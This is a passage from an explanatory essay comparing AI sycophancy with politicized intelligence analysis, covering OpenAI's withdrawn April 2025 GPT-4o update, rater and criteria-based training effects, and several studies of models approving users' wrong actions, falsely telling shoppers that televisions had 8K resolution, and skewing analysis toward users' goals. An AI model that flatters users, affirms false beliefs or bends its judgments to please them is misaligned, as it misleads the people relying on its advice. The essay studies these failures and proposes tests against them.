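This finding is compatible with the formula, which only multiplies the flattery a model already has. But the finding does limit what better ratings can achieve. If a model starts out flattering users 20 percent of the time because it has imitated polite people, neutral raters would leave it at 20 percent. Analysts, too, can agree with policymakers for reasons unrelated to ratings, as many may have done about Iraq's weapons.

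Replacing human raters with an AI model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Developers sometimes have one model grade another's answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write such criteria for values like supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning flattery. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

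The researchers trained some copies of a small model on these criteria and others on criteria that favored the opposite values. The copies trained on the original criteria wrongly agreed with users 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for the others. The difference is modest, and the researchers had chosen the 20 values because they were likely to cause trouble. But the difference appeared for all 20 and grew as training continued. Written standards can therefore reward agreement by accident, as readers can.

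### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users much more. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing it on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

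The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and the company believes its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in the balance between two signals can have this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal lowers the reward for a flattering answer by 0.2, while user ratings would raise it by 0.5 at full weight. If user ratings have a weight of 0.3, the total is −0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.05, so flattery is still penalized. At a weight of 0.5, the total is +0.05, so flattery is rewarded. With β = 0.1 and a model that initially flatters 20 percent of the time, training reduces flattery to 13 percent at the first weight and increases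 it to 29 percent at the second.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy. It gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

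The users' approval, like policymakers' praise of the CIA under Gates, couldn't show whether the answers were better or only more agreeable. The testers' doubts were more informative because the testers judged the answers against OpenAI's written principles rather than by how much they liked them. But like an analytic ombudsman, they couldn't stop the release.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to block a release over bad behavior even when users react well to it. These changes are sensible because they keep user approval from overriding all other concerns. A shorter account published a few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. As with delayed ratings of intelligence, measuring long-term satisfaction will help only if users find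 out whether the advice was right.

Outsiders can't tell exactly how much the thumbs-up data contributed. The company combined several changes in one update, described its explanation as an early assessment, and didn't publish a comparison with a version trained without the user ratings. It also said ChatGPT's memory of past conversations had made sycophancy worse in some cases.

### How people respond to flattering answers

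OpenAI's experience suggests that users like flattery, but experiments can show this more clearly. For *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases.

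Across all the tests, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. On general requests for advice, however, the researchers counted only answers that clearly approved or disapproved, which for the typical model meant 885 of 3,027. A model that usually gave practical suggestions without taking sides could therefore still have a high approval rate.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit quarrels and read an answer that approved or disapproved of their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants in all three experiments rated how right they had been, how willing they were to make amends, and how good the answers were.

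In the live chat, people who got approval rated themselves as about 25 percent more in the right than those who got disapproval, and were about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. The differences were larger in the imagined quarrels. Participants also rated the approving answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality across the three experiments. In the live chat and one of the other experiments, they were 13 percent more likely to say they would use the AI again. Some praised the approving chatbot as "objective" or "fair."

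In one experiment, researchers told half the participants that a person had written the answer and the other half that an AI had. Those told that an AI had written it trusted the source less, but its approval influenced their judgment just as much. Warning people that an answer comes from an AI may therefore not be enough to protect them from flattery.

These results show that people reward approval, but they show less clearly how much harm flattery does. In their 2025 preprint of the same title, the researchers report that they instructed the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. There was no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may have come from harsh criticism instead of flattery. In the live chats, nobody knew who had really been at fault, so some of the people who became surer of themselves may have been right.

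The difference in quality ratings is the more important result for training. It is fairly small, but the worked example shows that a small preference can have a large effect under strong optimization.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports a more encouraging experiment, in which researchers gave people AI advice on a wide range of preselected decisions. The model's language was measurably sycophantic, yet its advice made people's choices less polarized overall. A more sycophantic version reduced polarization less. The researchers think the useful information in the answers outweighed the flattery, though they accept that the result might differ on questions closer to a person's identity or pride.

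The two studies are compatible, because a quarrel with a friend is the kind of subject on which people want to hear that they were right. Policymakers ask both kinds of question. An official who asks about the range of an unfamiliar missile mostly wants information, while one who asks whether her own policy has failed has a much greater personal stake in the answer.

### Rating an answer after its consequences

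If people rate flattering answers too highly at first, developers could let them see the consequences of an answer before rating it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RLHS* with an AI shopping assistant. The assistant could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. One customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three had. An assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely said that two of them did.

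The researchers simulated purchases and their consequences so that real people would not have to buy bad televisions. A large language model played the customer. It decided what to buy, was told whether the product met the customer's needs, and only then chose which of two conversations it preferred. The researchers trained one assistant on these preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), and another on preferences given before the model was told the outcome.

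Then 200 real people each used one of the two assistants. They rated it immediately after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements. The researchers also scored each decision, giving 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirements, and up to 1 for buying one that did, depending on its price.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
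|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

A developer looking only at the first row would have concluded that the assistants were equally good, but people advised by the first assistant did slightly worse than if they had bought nothing. This is the clearest evidence so far that an adviser trained to please can satisfy people while leaving them worse off, because the researchers measured satisfaction separately from the value of the decision.

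As in the embassy example, delayed ratings rewarded honesty. But an AI judge supplied the preferences used in training, and real people only tried the finished assistants. The simulator could easily get the outcome right, because a television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't.

Simulating the outcome of an intelligence question would be much harder. Liang and colleagues keep the simulated outcome independent of the assistant's answer, so the assistant can't improve its rating by distorting it. That prevents manipulation, but it doesn't make the simulation accurate. In the embassy example, a correct forecast earned a rating of 60 percent and a wrong one 20 percent. Suppose a simulator ignores the evidence of a collapse and has the ceasefire collapse in only 20 percent of its runs, the usual rate. The expected ratings become:

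Report a collapse: 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 20 = 28 percent.

Report that the ceasefire will hold: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52 percent.

The simulation would teach the model to ignore the warning signs. Developers could avoid this by training on old cases with known outcomes, as long as the model couldn't remember them.

Shapira and colleagues propose a different remedy, subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false claim. In the first worked example, a penalty of 0.5 would cancel the advantage of flattery and leave flattery at 20 percent. They prove that, in theory, this kind of correction changes the rest of training as little as possible. They didn't train a model with it, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

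Penalizing a model for agreeing with false claims requires a program that can detect agreement and identify which claims are false. Developers can identify false claims about trivia, but nobody knows yet whether a forecast of a coup is false. Penalizing all agreement would produce a model that contradicts users who are right.

### What analysts have that models lack

An analyst who feels pressure to soften a report also has reasons to resist. She was trained to separate evidence from wishes, her colleagues may object if she doesn't, and a bad forecast can damage her reputation for years. These reasons aren't always enough, but they don't depend on the policymaker's approval. A model has only what its developers put into its training. If that training neither rewards honesty nor includes it in the examples the model imitates, it does nothing to preserve honesty.

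Training also provides much more feedback than an analyst gets. An analyst might receive a few dozen ratings a year and has to guess what would have pleased the reader more. In the experiment with written criteria, the developers' program adjusted the model over 1,000 steps, using more than 30,000 questions and scoring several answers to each. Comparing the scores removed the need to guess. Training is therefore a much more efficient way to find out what people like, including things they would be embarrassed to admit.

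Analysts can also be afraid to displease people because they fear for their careers, for example after a president fires one of their colleagues. An AI model has no career, but the people who build and test it do, and they could hesitate to delay a product that users seem to love. Pressure from above can therefore affect an AI system through its developers.

Another difference is that analysts usually write one report for many readers. Casey and Shultz got the same 1985 estimate on Iran, though Casey wanted it to support his policy and Shultz distrusted it. One report couldn't match both men's views. A chatbot writes a separate answer for each person, so it can tell one official that a ceasefire will hold and another that it will collapse. Shapira and colleagues point out that reward models can learn to favor agreement with users whatever their views, even from ratings by people on both sides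 of an issue. A diverse group of raters might therefore still produce a model that flatters each user.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much a model's answers change when the prompt includes information about the user. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented people, each containing a claim that a good adviser should question or handle carefully, and sent them to 14 models. Adding a paragraph about the person just before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. A description of someone else had little effect.

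All 14 models became more agreeable, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini. Without any description, their rates of inappropriate agreement already ranged from 0.2 to 48 percent. Such large differences suggest that developers' choices matter a great deal and that flattery is avoidable. The AI grader agreed with human judges about 92 percent of the time, so small differences between models may not mean much.

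The same models wrongly agreed 34 percent of the time with people who seemed closed to disagreement, and 14 percent of the time with people who seemed open to it. In Tetlock's experiments, people who knew a listener's views similarly shifted toward them. These similar results don't show that the causes are the same. A person may shift to avoid an awkward conversation, while a model may shift because it has imitated people who did, or because raters rewarded it for doing so.

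Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define sycophancy as affirming what users say they believe, whether or not it is correct. Like Pillar's definition of politicization, this one doesn't require intent, so investigators can look directly at how the answers change without asking whether anyone felt pressure.

### Asking the same question twice

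Investigators rarely know what an analyst would have written for a different policymaker, but anyone can check how a model would answer a different user by starting a new conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues ask each question once on its own and once with a wrong belief added, such as "I think the answer is X." If a model gets 15 out of 100 questions wrong without the belief and 40 wrong with it, subtracting the 15 mistakes it would have made anyway leaves an increase of 25 caused by the belief.

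*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which a simple statement of opinion led models to agree with a wrong belief 63.7 percent of the time on average. The rate ranged from 46.6 to 95.1 percent across seven model families.

An AI that changes its answer after hearing a user's opinion is not always flattering the user. *BASIL* (2025) points out that the opinion can be valid evidence. If an official who has served in Belgrade says that the Yugoslav army will stay united, a good analyst should give her view some weight. A test that counts every shift toward her view as sycophancy would wrongly penalize the analyst for doing so.

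One way around this is to tell the model what the user wants instead of what she believes, since a wish is much weaker evidence about the world. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) comes close to this approach. The researchers gave models data with a known effect hidden in it and varied the user's apparent goal. The models moved their estimates toward the implied goal and away from the true effect. A model can also resist a user's stated opinion and still skew its analysis toward her goals, so a test that uses only stated opinions may make it look more reliable than it is.

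That experiment is closer to an analyst's work than a trivia question is, because the models had to draw a conclusion from evidence. But no test of this kind on intelligence analysis or policy advice appears to have been published, though agencies may have run some in secret. Nobody outside the agencies can therefore say how much a model that summarizes reports for an official would shift its judgments.

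An agency could run such a test cheaply. It could give a model the same file of reports about the embassy and the ceasefire, and ask for the probability that the ceasefire would collapse before summer. In one version of the request the official would state no preference, in another she would say that she hopes to reopen the embassy, and in a third that she hopes to keep it closed. Suppose the answers averaged 69, 58 and 76 percent over many repetitions. Because the evidence was identical, the 18-point difference between the last two could only come from her wishes.

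The agency should also use old cases to check whether the answers are accurate, because a model that gives 50 percent every time would pass the test for flattery and still be useless. The agency should read the full answers too, because a model could give the same probability in all three versions and still move the welcome evidence to the first paragraph.

The agency could try a version of the test on its analysts by giving several groups the same file and telling each group something different about the reader. It would need many analysts for a clear result, because each could take part only once and some would guess the purpose. But a model can answer the same question a thousand times in an afternoon, with no memory of earlier attempts.
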